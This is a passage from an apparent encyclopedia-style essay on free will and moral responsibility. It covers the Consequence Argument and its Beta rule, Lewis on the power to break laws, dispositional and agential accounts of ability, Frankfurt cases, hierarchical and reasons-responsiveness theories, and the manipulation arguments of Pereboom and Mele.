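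The encyclopedia's entry on compatibilism has a similar case, in which Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily picks the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. Her case also shows that a person can happily do what she wants even when she has only one option.

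J. L. Austin found the opposite problem. A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He chose to hole it and tried to, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had chosen to. The golfer seems to mean that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions.

Many incompatibilists prefer a categorical analysis, which has no "if she had chosen to":

*A person could have done otherwise at a certain time if and only if it was possible, with everything up to that time held fixed, that she did otherwise then.*

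This definition gives the right answer for Luke, because his phobia is one of the things held fixed. But if determinism is true and we also hold the laws fixed, it implies that nobody can ever do otherwise. A compatibilist will reply that the definition assumes incompatibilism from the start. The definition also seems too broad if some events are random. With the whole past held fixed, it may be possible that Mara picks the winning numbers in tomorrow's lottery, but she isn't able to pick them in any sense that gives her control over whether she wins.

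### The Consequence Argument

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen tried to derive incompatibilism from premises that compatibilists would also accept. If determinism is true, Mara's vote is a consequence of the laws of nature and the state of the world before people existed. Neither is up to her, so their consequences, including her vote, are not up to her either.

His best-known formal version needs some symbols. "□*p*" means that *p* is logically necessary, and "*p* → *q*" means that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* false. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody has ever been in a position to choose whether it is. Van Inwagen proposed two rules for N:

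- **Alpha:** From □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about logical necessities.
- **Beta:** From N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about *p*, or about whether *q* is true if *p* is, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

He supported Beta with examples. One was that if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

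Let H be the complete state of the world at some moment before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be the fact that Mara raises her hand.

| Step | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. □((H & L) → P) | The past and the laws together guarantee that Mara raises her hand. | Determinism |
| 2. □(H → (L → P)) | The past guarantees that, if these are the laws, she raises her hand. | Rewording of 1 |
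| 3. N(H → (L → P)) | Nobody has a choice about whether this holds. | 2 and Alpha |
| 4. NH | Nobody has a choice about the distant past. | Premise |
| 5. N(L → P) | Nobody has a choice about whether, if these are the laws, she raises her hand. | 3, 4 and Beta |
| 6. NL | Nobody has a choice about the laws. | Premise |
| 7. NP | Nobody, including Mara, has or ever had a choice about whether she raises her hand. | 5, 6 and Beta |

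P could stand for any other truth, so if the argument works and determinism is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Van Inwagen uses Beta to conclude that nobody had a choice about Mara's vote, not that the vote was logically necessary. This separates his argument from the fatalist's, which contains a mistake that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains. The fatalist starts from the fact that, necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain. She adds that it is true that it will rain, and concludes that rain is necessary. This does not follow, because only the if-then statement is necessary.

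Early critics used the conditional analysis against Beta. Suppose having a choice about something means that one would change it if one tried. Anyone who tried to change the past or the laws would fail, so steps 4 and 6 are true. But if Mara had tried to keep her hand down, she would have succeeded, so step 7 is false. Incompatibilists answered that they were more confident in Beta than in any conditional analysis, and Luke's case gives some reason for that confidence.

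### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a better objection to Beta. They first showed that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about *p* and *q* together:

1. □(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))) is a truth of logic.
2. So N(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))), by Alpha.
3. If N*p*, then N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)), by Beta.
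4. If N*q* as well, then N(*p* & *q*), by Beta again.

Suppose Mara has a fair coin in her pocket that she could toss but doesn't. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody has a choice about *p*, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and nobody has a choice about *q* for the same reason. But Mara has a choice about whether *p* and *q* are both true, since she could make one of them false by tossing the coin. Alpha seems beyond doubt, so Beta must be invalid.

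Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the meaning of his operator. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) discusses a version in which a truth is "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to act in a way such that, if they did, it might be false. This version avoids the problem with the coin because if Mara tossed it, it might land heads, so "the coin does not land heads" was never untouchable.

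David Widerker had suggested a different repair, which replaces Beta with a safer rule: if *p* is untouchable, and *p* logically guarantees *q*, then *q* is untouchable. The proof is short. If *p* is untouchable, it would still be true whatever anyone did, out of all the things they are able to do. Since *p* guarantees *q*, *q* would still be true too. The argument then needs only three steps:

1. The truth that H and L both hold is untouchable.
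2. Necessarily, if H and L both hold, Mara raises her hand.
3. So the truth that she raises her hand is untouchable.

Van Inwagen once felt nearly certain of the original Beta, and its failure left him less confident in his revised rule. Hausmann argues that this doubt is unnecessary because the revised rule can be proved from standard principles for reasoning about what would happen if things were different. If Hausmann is right, anyone who accepts those principles but rejects the argument's conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

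But the repair makes the premise less obvious. Almost everyone agrees that nobody can change the past or the laws. The new premise is that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the past or the laws might have been different. Benjamin Schnieder has pointed out that the argument is persuasive largely because its premises seem plausible in ordinary terms, and that it becomes less persuasive when the terms become technical.

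### Are we able to break the laws?

David Lewis had already attacked this kind of premise in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). Suppose determinism is true and Mara raises her hand. If she had kept it down, the past or the laws would have had to be different too. If the laws had been the same, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. Lewis thought instead that the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when a small event would have let her decide differently. He called this event a miracle because it would be contrary to our actual laws, though not to the laws of that imagined world.

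It may seem to follow that if Mara could have kept her hand down, she had the power to break a law of nature. Lewis distinguished two things this could mean:

- **Weak sense:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
- **Strong sense:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, her act would itself have broken a law or caused a law to be broken.

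Lewis agreed that nobody is able to break a law in the strong sense. If Mara threw a stone faster than light, the throw itself would break a law. But keeping her hand down is an ordinary thing to do. If she had kept it down, the miracle would have come first, perhaps in a few of her neurons, and helped to cause her decision. Her act would not have been the miracle or caused it. Lewis concluded that a compatibilist needs to credit her with only the weak ability.

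This challenges the repaired argument. The premise that nobody can touch the laws is obviously true if it means that nobody can cause a law to be broken. But the proof works only if it means that no law would be broken if anyone did something they are able to do, which Lewis denies.

Compatibilists can also explain why the past seems closed and the future open. Mara's deliberation affects what she chooses, and her choice affects whether the roof stops leaking, but nothing she does affects what happened yesterday. On this view, the past is fixed in the sense that we cannot *cause* it to be different, whether or not determinism is true. Incompatibilists prefer the simpler idea that people can do only what is consistent with the actual past and laws of nature. Both ideas fit the ordinary belief that the past and the laws limit what we can do.

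Van Inwagen replied to Lewis that even the weak ability would be an ability to perform miracles, which nobody has. Graham (2017), reviewing van Inwagen's collection *Thinking about Free Will*, defends Lewis with an example. Alice has a button in front of her and doesn't press it because she has no desire to. She says that of course she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand, since she wouldn't have pressed it otherwise. So Alice was able to press the button, and if she had pressed it, the very recent past would have been different. Nobody would call this a power to change the past, and the example does not assume determinism.

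Van Inwagen would say that Alice was not able to press the button, because she had no desire to. He has argued that people are rarely able to do anything other than what they do. That is a lot to accept in order to avoid Lewis's conclusion. A libertarian can accept less and reply that Alice could have pressed the button on a sudden whim, with no earlier desire. The past up to her decision would then have been the same. The example makes the weak ability seem less strange, but it does not show that people have it.

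In *Ginet's Principle* (2025), van Inwagen defends the view that our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past. He argues that if someone did anything else they are able to do, history would still share at least some momentary states of the world with actual history. If determinism is true, this rules out the view that the past would have differed all the way back under the same laws, because two histories with the same deterministic laws cannot share a moment and then differ. It does not rule out Lewis's proposal, in which history is the same until shortly before the decision and the laws are slightly different. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, many philosophers still think that giving up either the fixed past or the fixed laws is too much to accept for the sake of compatibilism.

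Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world does not require the ability to perform miracles. But she thinks he cannot rule out that people have this ability, because he holds that laws summarise the patterns in what happens and do not force anything to happen. She argues that he needs a broadly conditional account of ability to fix the problem, and incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts.

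Luke's case shows why we need some account of ability. He can go outside only if he chooses to, and he can do nothing to make himself choose to, so he can't go outside. If determinism is true, Mara can keep her hand down only if the past or the laws of nature are different, and she can do nothing to make them different. If this reasoning works for Luke, an incompatibilist will ask why it doesn't work for her. Lewis showed that the compatibilist doesn't have to credit Mara with magical powers, but he didn't show that she had the ordinary power to keep her hand down.

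He seems to have kept looking for an answer. In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss an outline found among his papers after he died in 2001. In it, he proposed that a person is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". Luke's phobia looks like an obstacle, while Mara seems to have faced none. But an incompatibilist can ask why a past that guaranteed her vote does not count as an obstacle to her voting differently.

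### Abilities as dispositions

Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara have tried to explain the difference between Luke and Mara by comparing abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if it sits in a cupboard for ever, and even if the past determined that it would never break. A glass packed in foam is fragile too, although the foam would stop it from breaking in a fall. In the same way, people may keep an ability even when something ensures that they won't use it.

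A simple conditional does not define fragility either. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who will make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is fragile now. Lewis proposed asking instead whether the glass would break if someone struck it and it *kept* the properties it has in itself, such as the way its molecules bond.

In 2004 Vihvelin applied this idea to people. Her analysis relies on a person's intrinsic properties, which belong to the person rather than the surroundings. Mara is able to keep her hand down if she has some set of these properties such that, if she chose to keep it down and kept the properties for long enough, the choice and the properties would together cause her to do it, with nothing else needed from within her. Her muscles, nerves and understanding of the vote seem to be enough. Determinism takes none of them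 away, and Vihvelin does not need to hold the laws of nature fixed, because they are not among Mara's intrinsic properties. Luke's phobia is one of his intrinsic properties, so the analysis may seem to explain how he differs from Mara.

Randolph Clarke showed that Vihvelin had not solved the problem. Her definition requires only that Luke have *some* set of intrinsic properties such that, if he chose to go outside and kept those properties, he would go outside. His healthy legs and nerves meet this condition, since he can carry out any choice he makes. His phobia prevents him from choosing to go outside, but the set does not need to include it. So Vihvelin's analysis still implies that Luke is able to go outside, as the simple conditional analysis did.

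A dispositionalist could also require Luke to be able to *choose* to go outside. But we then need a test for whether he can. If the test is what would happen if he chose to choose, Locke's regress returns. A more promising test is whether he would choose to go out if he had a good enough reason, such as a fire in the house. This test depends on how Luke responds to reasons, not just on what his body can do. Vihvelin later gave up the view that free will consists only in the kind of ability she had analysed.

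The comparison with fragility works best for general abilities. It explains why a pianist still has the ability to play while she is asleep. But incompatibilists never denied that people whose actions are determined have skills. They ask whether Mara could have used hers differently on that occasion, and a compatibilist still has to argue that only skill and opportunity matter.

### One state of mind, two futures

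In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), List accepts that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, and does not replace it with a conditional or a disposition. He argues that determinism leaves this possibility open if we describe people as agents and not as collections of particles.

His argument uses the idea that many slightly different physical states can realise the same psychological state. Suppose two physical states, A1 and A2, differ only in the positions of a few molecules in Mara's brain, and both would realise the same thoughts, feelings and wishes. The laws are deterministic, so each physical state has only one future.

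| | What happened | What could have happened, according to List |
|---|---|---|
| Physical state just before the decision | A1 | A2 |
| Mara's state of mind | Undecided about the roof | Undecided about the roof |
| Physical state that must follow | B1 | B2 |
| What Mara does | Raises her hand | Keeps her hand down |

Mara can only raise her hand if we hold the physical state A1 fixed, but both votes are possible if we hold only her state of mind fixed. The histories leading to the two votes can match psychologically right up to the decision. They differ physically at every earlier time, because deterministic laws would have kept them the same if they had ever matched physically.

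List thinks the second kind of possibility, which he calls agential, is what matters for free will. Our best theories of human behaviour describe people as choosing between options, and he thinks we should take those theories as seriously as physics. He says van Inwagen makes a "category mistake" by moving from facts about particles to a conclusion about what an agent can do. The argument is not about agents if we keep to the physical level, and at the psychological level it needs the premise that people's past thoughts and actions determine what they do next, which List considers false.

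This view handles Luke's case better than Lewis's or Vihvelin's does. Luke's phobia is part of his state of mind, so List holds it fixed, and Luke doesn't choose to go outside in any history where he still has it. The exact positions of Mara's molecules are not part of her state of mind, so List allows them to vary. List therefore has a principled reason to say that Mara could have done otherwise and Luke could not.

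Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List has built compatibilism into his definition. List assumes that only the psychological past limits what an agent can do, and an incompatibilist thinks the physical past does too. Birch then constructs a version of the Consequence Argument that covers both levels. In the small model, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can change the physical past that led to A1.
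2. Nobody can change the law that B1 follows A1.
3. Nobody can change the fact that B1 realises Mara's raising her hand.
4. So nobody can change the fact that she raises her hand.

Birch expects List to answer that "can" belongs only to the psychological level. But people often use the word about physical events too. It seems to make perfect sense, for example, for someone to say that she can try to stop a virus spreading but cannot stop it mutating. Birch's argument depends on the principle that an agent can bring about a future only if that future is physically possible, given the past. He admits that a compatibilist could reject this principle, and List has good reason to. So Birch shows that List's framework does not refute the Consequence Argument, but not that List is wrong about what agents can do.

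Other critics look for a link between the levels that List cannot reject. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, given assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* offers an example, the "atomic slit case", intended to show that physical details can affect what is possible for an agent. In *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, Peck argues that List still relies on a hypothetical kind of possibility. Mara's case suggests why. Saying that she could have kept her hand down means that she would have done so if her brain had been in A2, when it was actually in A1. This looks like another conditional, though one about molecules instead of choices.

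A possibility that appears only when we leave out details may also give Mara less than she wanted. A casino's description of a roulette wheel leaves every number open, even if deterministic laws already settle that the ball will land on 17. List can answer that a roulette wheel has no free will, however many numbers are open, because it is not an agent, has no reasons and controls nothing. But then Mara's control must come from something other than open possibilities. In the model, her vote depended on the positions of a few molecules she did not choose and knew nothing about. Libertarians who think that free choices are undetermined face a similar difficulty, because they also have to explain how Mara, and not chance, settled which way she voted.

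## Being the source of one's own action

Mara's control over her vote may depend on how the vote came about, if it doesn't depend on an open future. Philosophers have paid much more attention to this idea since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt published an argument that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided doing.

### The device that stayed idle

In the earlier example, Mara votes on a motion to dismiss a colleague for a theft that she knows he did not commit. Now suppose that a neurosurgeon called Black wants the motion to pass. During an operation months ago, he secretly put a device in Mara's brain that monitors her thinking. If it detects that she is about to decide against the motion, it will stimulate her brain so that she decides in favour and raises her hand. But Mara wants her colleague's office, so she decides on her own to support the motion, and the device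 never stimulates her brain.

Mara could not have voted or even decided differently. Yet it would be odd to excuse her, since she decided and acted just as she would have without the device. Frankfurt used a case like this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) to conclude that moral responsibility does not require alternative possibilities. The version with a device comes from John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982). In Frankfurt's own version, Black might have used a threat, a potion or hypnosis, and Frankfurt added that a machine or blind natural forces could take Black's place.

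Frankfurt explained that "I couldn't have done otherwise" usually works as an excuse because we assume it explains why the person acted. If a bully forces a boy to steal, the threat removes the boy's alternatives and also causes the theft. Black's device removes Mara's alternatives but plays no part in causing her vote, so mentioning it would not excuse her. Frankfurt proposed a different principle, that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Even if the past determined someone's action, she may also have acted because she really wanted to, so this principle allows for responsibility in a deterministic world.

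Locke's man in the locked room is an earlier but weaker version of Mara's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out that the man could not leave but could have decided to try. If we hold him responsible for anything, it may be for deciding to stay, and he had an alternative to that decision. In Mara's case, Black's device rules out deciding otherwise as well as acting otherwise.

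Still, Mara had one small alternative. She could have begun to decide against the motion, and then she would not have supported it *on her own*. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to make anyone responsible. If the device had taken over, Mara would have been Black's puppet, and it is hard to see how that possibility could make her responsible now. Some of Frankfurt's critics reply that the flicker matters because it shows that nothing had determined her actual decision.

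### How does the device know?

The device needs some sign of what Mara is about to decide. Frankfurt imagined a man whose face always twitches when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Let Mara blush when she is about to do something shameful, and let the device stay off if she blushes. David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet argued that any such sign leads to a dilemma:

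- If the blush guarantees that she will support the motion, or comes with something that guarantees it, then earlier events determined her decision. An incompatibilist has no reason to agree that she is responsible for it.
- If the blush does not guarantee it, she could have blushed and then decided against the motion while the device stayed off. In that case she had a real alternative.

So no version of the story seems to contain both a person who is clearly responsible and a person who has no alternatives.

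Pereboom tried to repair the case by changing what sets off the device. In his example, which the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes, Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only for moral reasons, and only after paying them a certain amount of attention. He can choose to pay that much attention, though he might still decide to cheat. Without his knowledge, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make him decide to cheat if his attention reaches that level. It never does, and Joe decides to cheat on his own.

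Joe cannot decide to be honest, because he would first have to think harder about morality, and the device would respond by making him cheat. Yet nothing determines his decision, since at every moment before it he could have started to think harder. If he had, he would not have been to blame for cheating. Pereboom argues that this alternative cannot be what makes Joe blameworthy for his actual decision, because Joe had no idea that thinking harder about morality would free him from blame.

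A defender of alternative possibilities can reply that Joe ought to have thought harder about morality whether or not he knew about the device, and that we blame him because he could have done so and didn't. This plausibly explains why we blame many ordinary cheats. Pereboom's case avoids the dilemma, but it does not clearly show that Joe's blame is independent of what he could have done instead.

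In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to do without a sign. They describe a second process in a man's brain that will produce a certain decision at a set moment unless he makes that decision himself then. For the example to work, this process must also block the brain activity that would realise any other decision. Critics say it is hard to distinguish a brain in which every other decision is blocked from one in which the decision is determined.

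### Why an idle device does not settle the matter

Even if one of these cases succeeds, determinism could still be a threat. Black's device played no part in Mara's vote. If determinism is true, the past and the laws did not merely stand by in case she changed her mind, because they produced the very deliberation that led to her vote. Fischer's 1982 article already argued that an incompatibilist could agree with Frankfurt about alternatives. Such an incompatibilist can use an argument about sourcehood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts like this:

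1. A person acts of her own free will only if she is the ultimate source of her action.
2. If determinism is true, nobody is the ultimate source of any action.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will.

To be the ultimate source of an action, a person must contribute something that the action requires, and nothing outside her can have been enough to bring about that contribution. Premise 2 then follows almost directly from the definition of determinism, and few compatibilists deny it. (Galen Strawson argues that nobody could be the ultimate source of her actions even if determinism is false.) Compatibilists usually reject premise 1. They think Mara can be the source of her vote in a more modest sense, as a spring can be the source of a river although the water first fell as rain. They then have to explain what this sense is, and why a craving or a brainwasher can take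 it away when ordinary causes don't.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt gave his own answer in an article of 1971, which starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, sets out the terms:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug.
- A person's will is the desire that actually leads her to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
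- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt illustrated the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want this desire to make him take it, so he has the second-order desire without the matching volition.

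The best-known examples are three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible.

| | What he wants his will to be | Frankfurt's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | He wants his desire to abstain to win, but the craving wins | His will is not free, and he does not take the drug of his own free will |
| Willing addict | He is glad that the craving moves him | His will is not free, but he takes the drug of his own free will |
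| Wanton | He does not care which desire wins | He has no second-order volitions, so his will cannot agree with them |

The willing addict's will is not free, because he would have taken the drug even if he had hated his craving for it. But he acts on a desire he wants to act on, so Frankfurt holds him responsible for taking the drug. For Frankfurt, then, responsibility does not require free will.

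The wanton may have conflicting desires, as the unwilling addict does, but he takes no side. Frankfurt thought that animals and young children are wantons and that a creature without second-order volitions is not a person. One objection, in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that most of us would still call an adult wanton a person.

On this theory, a cause inside someone's head may or may not count as her own. The Mara who dreads being in a minority resembles the unwilling addict if she wishes that the dread did not move her, and the willing addict if she thinks loyalty to the majority is a fine motive. The theory does not require her second-order desires to come from outside the brain or to lack causes. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* defends a recent version in which people gradually train themselves to approve or reject their impulses, and deterministic causes explain why some become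 better at it than others.

### Why the higher desire should count

An addict's craving does not represent what he really wants merely because he has it, and it is not obvious why his desire to be free of the craving should either. If a third-order desire has to endorse that second-order desire, then a fourth has to endorse the third, and so on. Gary Watson argues in the introduction to his 1982 anthology *Free Will* that higher-order desires are just more desires and have no special authority. A person could even be a wanton one level up, if he had desires about his cravings but did not care which of those desires prevailed.

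Frankfurt replied that a person can stop the regress by committing himself decisively to a desire, so that no further question remains for him. But then the commitment ends the regress, not a higher-order desire, and a person can surely commit himself to a course of action without first considering his desires about his desires. When Mara decides what to do about the roof, she thinks about damp and money, not her own motives.

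In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) took this as a reason to look for a different kind of motive instead of a higher one. He distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees no good at all in doing so. To value something is to judge it good or worth doing, and Watson follows Plato in thinking that such judgements can move people by themselves. On this account, a person acts unfreely when her own desires prevent her from doing what she most values.

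This stops the regress, since a judgement that something is worth doing does not need a second judgement to make it the person's own view. But Watson admits that his distinction does not explain how weakness differs from compulsion. Locke's drunkard and a hopeless addict both act against what they value, though the drunkard may have been able to resist. The distinction also has difficulty with people who wholeheartedly do what they judge to be second best. Someone who skips a worthy lecture to lie in the sun, and has no regrets, does not seem to be controlled by an alien desire.

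Both accounts also ignore where people's attitudes came from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* want what their rulers have conditioned them to want, and they may be glad that they want it. Watson used this example to object to Frankfurt's theory, and acknowledged in a footnote that his own theory has the same problem.

### Sanity

Susan Wolf took up this problem in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). She imagined JoJo, the beloved son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up watching his father at work and comes to share his values. As an adult, JoJo has people tortured on a whim. He does what he wants, wants to have those desires, and thinks his way of life is good. He meets Frankfurt's and Watson's conditions for being a free agent, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible. She thinks that after such a childhood, he could not help becoming someone who cannot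 see that torture is wrong.

She does not require JoJo to have created the self from which he acts, because none of us did. He lacks sanity, which she defines as the ability to understand the world as it is, including what is right and wrong. A sane person can notice that some of her values are bad and try to change them. This explains why JoJo's upbringing took away his responsibility while an ordinary upbringing need not. The explanation holds whether or not either upbringing determined how the person turned out.

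Wolf thinks responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has shown that she has this ability, so she may deserve praise even if she could not have done anything else. According to tradition, Martin Luther refused to recant with the words "Here I stand. I can do no other", and people tend to admire him more for it. Reid would have objected. When people said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise, Reid answered that this praises Cato's constitution, which Cato did not make. Others credit Luther for the earlier choices that formed his conscience, when he still had alternatives.

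Wolf requires more for blame. Mara deserves it for betraying her colleague only if she was able to do better, so we again have to ask what "able" means. Wolf must also assume that some values are correct and that JoJo cannot see them. Many people will accept this about torture, but it is less comfortable to apply it to slave owners or anyone else whose whole society shared their mistakes, because we then have to decide whether they could not see the truth or preferred not to look.

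### Responding to reasons

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most detailed theory of how someone can control an action without having alternatives. In their example, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go any other way, but he did not need to. She guided the car to the right, even though she could not have made it go elsewhere. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control*, and they think it is all the control that responsibility requires. An agent has it when the process that produces the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

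They call the way an action comes about its "mechanism". When Mara votes to dismiss her colleague, the mechanism is her ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the same kind of process and change the reasons. If she had learned that the real thief was about to confess and expose her, her deliberation would have led her to keep her hand down. The device would then have made her vote for dismissal anyway, but through a different mechanism. So her actual deliberation responds to reasons even though she could not have voted otherwise.

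A mechanism can respond to reasons more or less well. Fischer and Ravizza reject the demand that a person would act differently whenever she had a sufficient reason to. That would excuse everyone who acts from weakness of will. But it is too little to require only that some reason or other would have made a difference. A man who would stop attacking people only if they wore green hats does not have much control. Their standard, *moderate reasons-responsiveness*, has two parts:

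- **Receptivity** is the capacity to recognise reasons. The person must recognise them in a regular pattern that others could understand, and at least some of them must be moral reasons.
- **Reactivity** is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Here it is enough that, in at least one possible situation with the same mechanism, the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

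An ordinary thief who steals a scarf to sell it would have left it alone if a guard had been watching. A kleptomaniac who would have taken it whatever the risk is not reactive to reasons, though he may be receptive to them, since he can see why he shouldn't steal. The man in the green hat example has the opposite problem, because the reasons he recognises form no sensible pattern.

The requirement for reactivity is much weaker than the one for receptivity, and critics have attacked it. Perhaps the kleptomaniac would stop if someone pointed a gun at him, just as Luke might flee his house if it were on fire. The theory then seems to imply that both have enough control in everyday life. Fischer and Ravizza hold that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. That is hard to believe of a phobia that only a fire could overcome. They can also say that an extreme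 threat sets off a different mechanism, but they offer no general rule for telling when two actions come from the same mechanism. Without such a rule, it is tempting to count mechanisms in whatever way gives the verdict one wants.

The theory can easily accommodate causes in the brain. Mara's deliberation is presumably a brain process, and finding the neurons involved would not make it any less responsive to reasons. The process is responsive if different reasons would have led to a different vote. A seizure that jerked her arm upwards would have done so whatever she was voting on. A tumour like the schoolteacher's reduces responsibility to the extent that it makes a person's decisions less sensitive to reasons. Determinism doesn't prevent this sensitivity, any more than it prevents a thermostat from being sensitive to heat. An incompatibilist will answer that the thermostat is not to blame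 for the temperature, but a thermostat cannot recognise reasons at all, let alone moral ones.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own, because a scientist could install a responsive process in someone overnight. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it. As children grow up, they come to see that their choices affect the world, and to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. They must base this view of themselves on evidence, which is meant to rule out a scientist installing the view too. Accepting responsibility for acting on deliberation in general covers later acts of the same kind, so Mara does not have to accept it again before each vote.

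It is odd, though, to make responsibility depend on what people believe about themselves. If a philosophy book convinced someone that nobody is ever a fair target of blame, he would apparently no longer own his deliberation, and could therefore escape blame for a crime.

### Professor Plum

Pereboom tries to show with his four-case argument that none of these conditions is enough. In each case Professor Plum kills White for his own advantage, and the cases differ only in the origin of his reasoning. Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions in all four. He often reasons selfishly, so the killing is not out of character. He acts on a desire that he wants to act on, and the desire is not irresistible. He would not have decided to kill her if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can also understand moral reasons, and often acts on them when his selfish reasons are weak.

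| | What determines Plum's decision |
|---|---|
| Case 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning strongly selfish on this occasion |
| Case 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that he would make this decision in these circumstances |
| Case 3 | His community trained him to reason in this way before he was old enough to prevent it |
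| Case 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything |

The argument runs:

1. In Case 1, Plum is not responsible for deciding to kill White.
2. No difference between one case and the next could explain why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. So he is not responsible in Case 4.
4. Case 4 involves nothing except ordinary determinism.
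5. So if determinism is true, people are not responsible for what they do.

Pereboom uses "responsible" in the sense of basic desert. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. He argues that the explanation cannot be that other people were using Plum, because we would judge Cases 1 and 2 the same way if a machine that nobody had designed had produced the same effects.

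### Ernie and the goddess

Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), needs only one case. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws and the complete state of the world, and works out that if she assembles a zygote from certain atoms and places it in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings the event about. She does so. Ernie grows up normally, with no further interference, and becomes thoughtful and self-controlled. Thirty years later he weighs his options, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it, as Diana had planned. Mele's argument is:

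1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no important difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or is responsible for anything.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion. His example makes premise 2 stronger and premise 1 weaker than Plum's first case does. Nobody presses a button in Ernie's brain, so it is harder to find anything wrong with how he decides, but also less obvious that he is unfree.

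### Saying that manipulation is different

A *soft-line* reply, in Michael McKenna's terms, accepts that Plum is not responsible in at least one of the manipulation cases but denies that this shows he would not be responsible under ordinary determinism. The obvious place to object is between Cases 1 and 2. In Pereboom's original 2001 version of Case 1, neuroscientists had created Plum and controlled his thinking from moment to moment. Demetriou argues in *The Soft-line Solution* that such manipulation undermines Plum's agency, so that the killing is not really his act. If so, the case does not show that an agent can meet compatibilist conditions and still lack responsibility.

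Pereboom's 2014 version, with the single button, is partly a response. He points out that stubbing a toe or hearing that one's team has lost can also make a person briefly more selfish without making her less of an agent. But this makes it less clear that the button excuses Plum, since we don't usually excuse a murderer because he had just stubbed his toe. Matheson thinks Pereboom did not need to weaken the example (*In defence of the Four-Case Argument*, 2015).

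*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) takes the soft line even against the new version. It compares Case 1 to cases like Davidson's climber, where a person's mental states cause a movement in the wrong way for it to be an intentional action. In Case 1, the causal process is of the wrong kind because it includes direct manipulation by another agent, which ordinary deterministic causes don't involve. If the argument works, Pereboom loses his starting point. But if a natural force replaced the neuroscientists, many people would still want to excuse Plum, even though no other agent was involved.

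Fischer and Ravizza's theory also suggests a difference between the first two cases. In Case 1, Plum has taken responsibility for his usual deliberation but not for a process that starts when someone else presses a button. In Case 2, he has reasoned selfishly since childhood and may well have made this way of reasoning his own. Pereboom replies that it cannot matter whether the scientists acted a few seconds or forty years before the murder. A defender of the theory can answer that what Plum did during those years matters, rather than how many there were, although the scientists also knew that he would do it.

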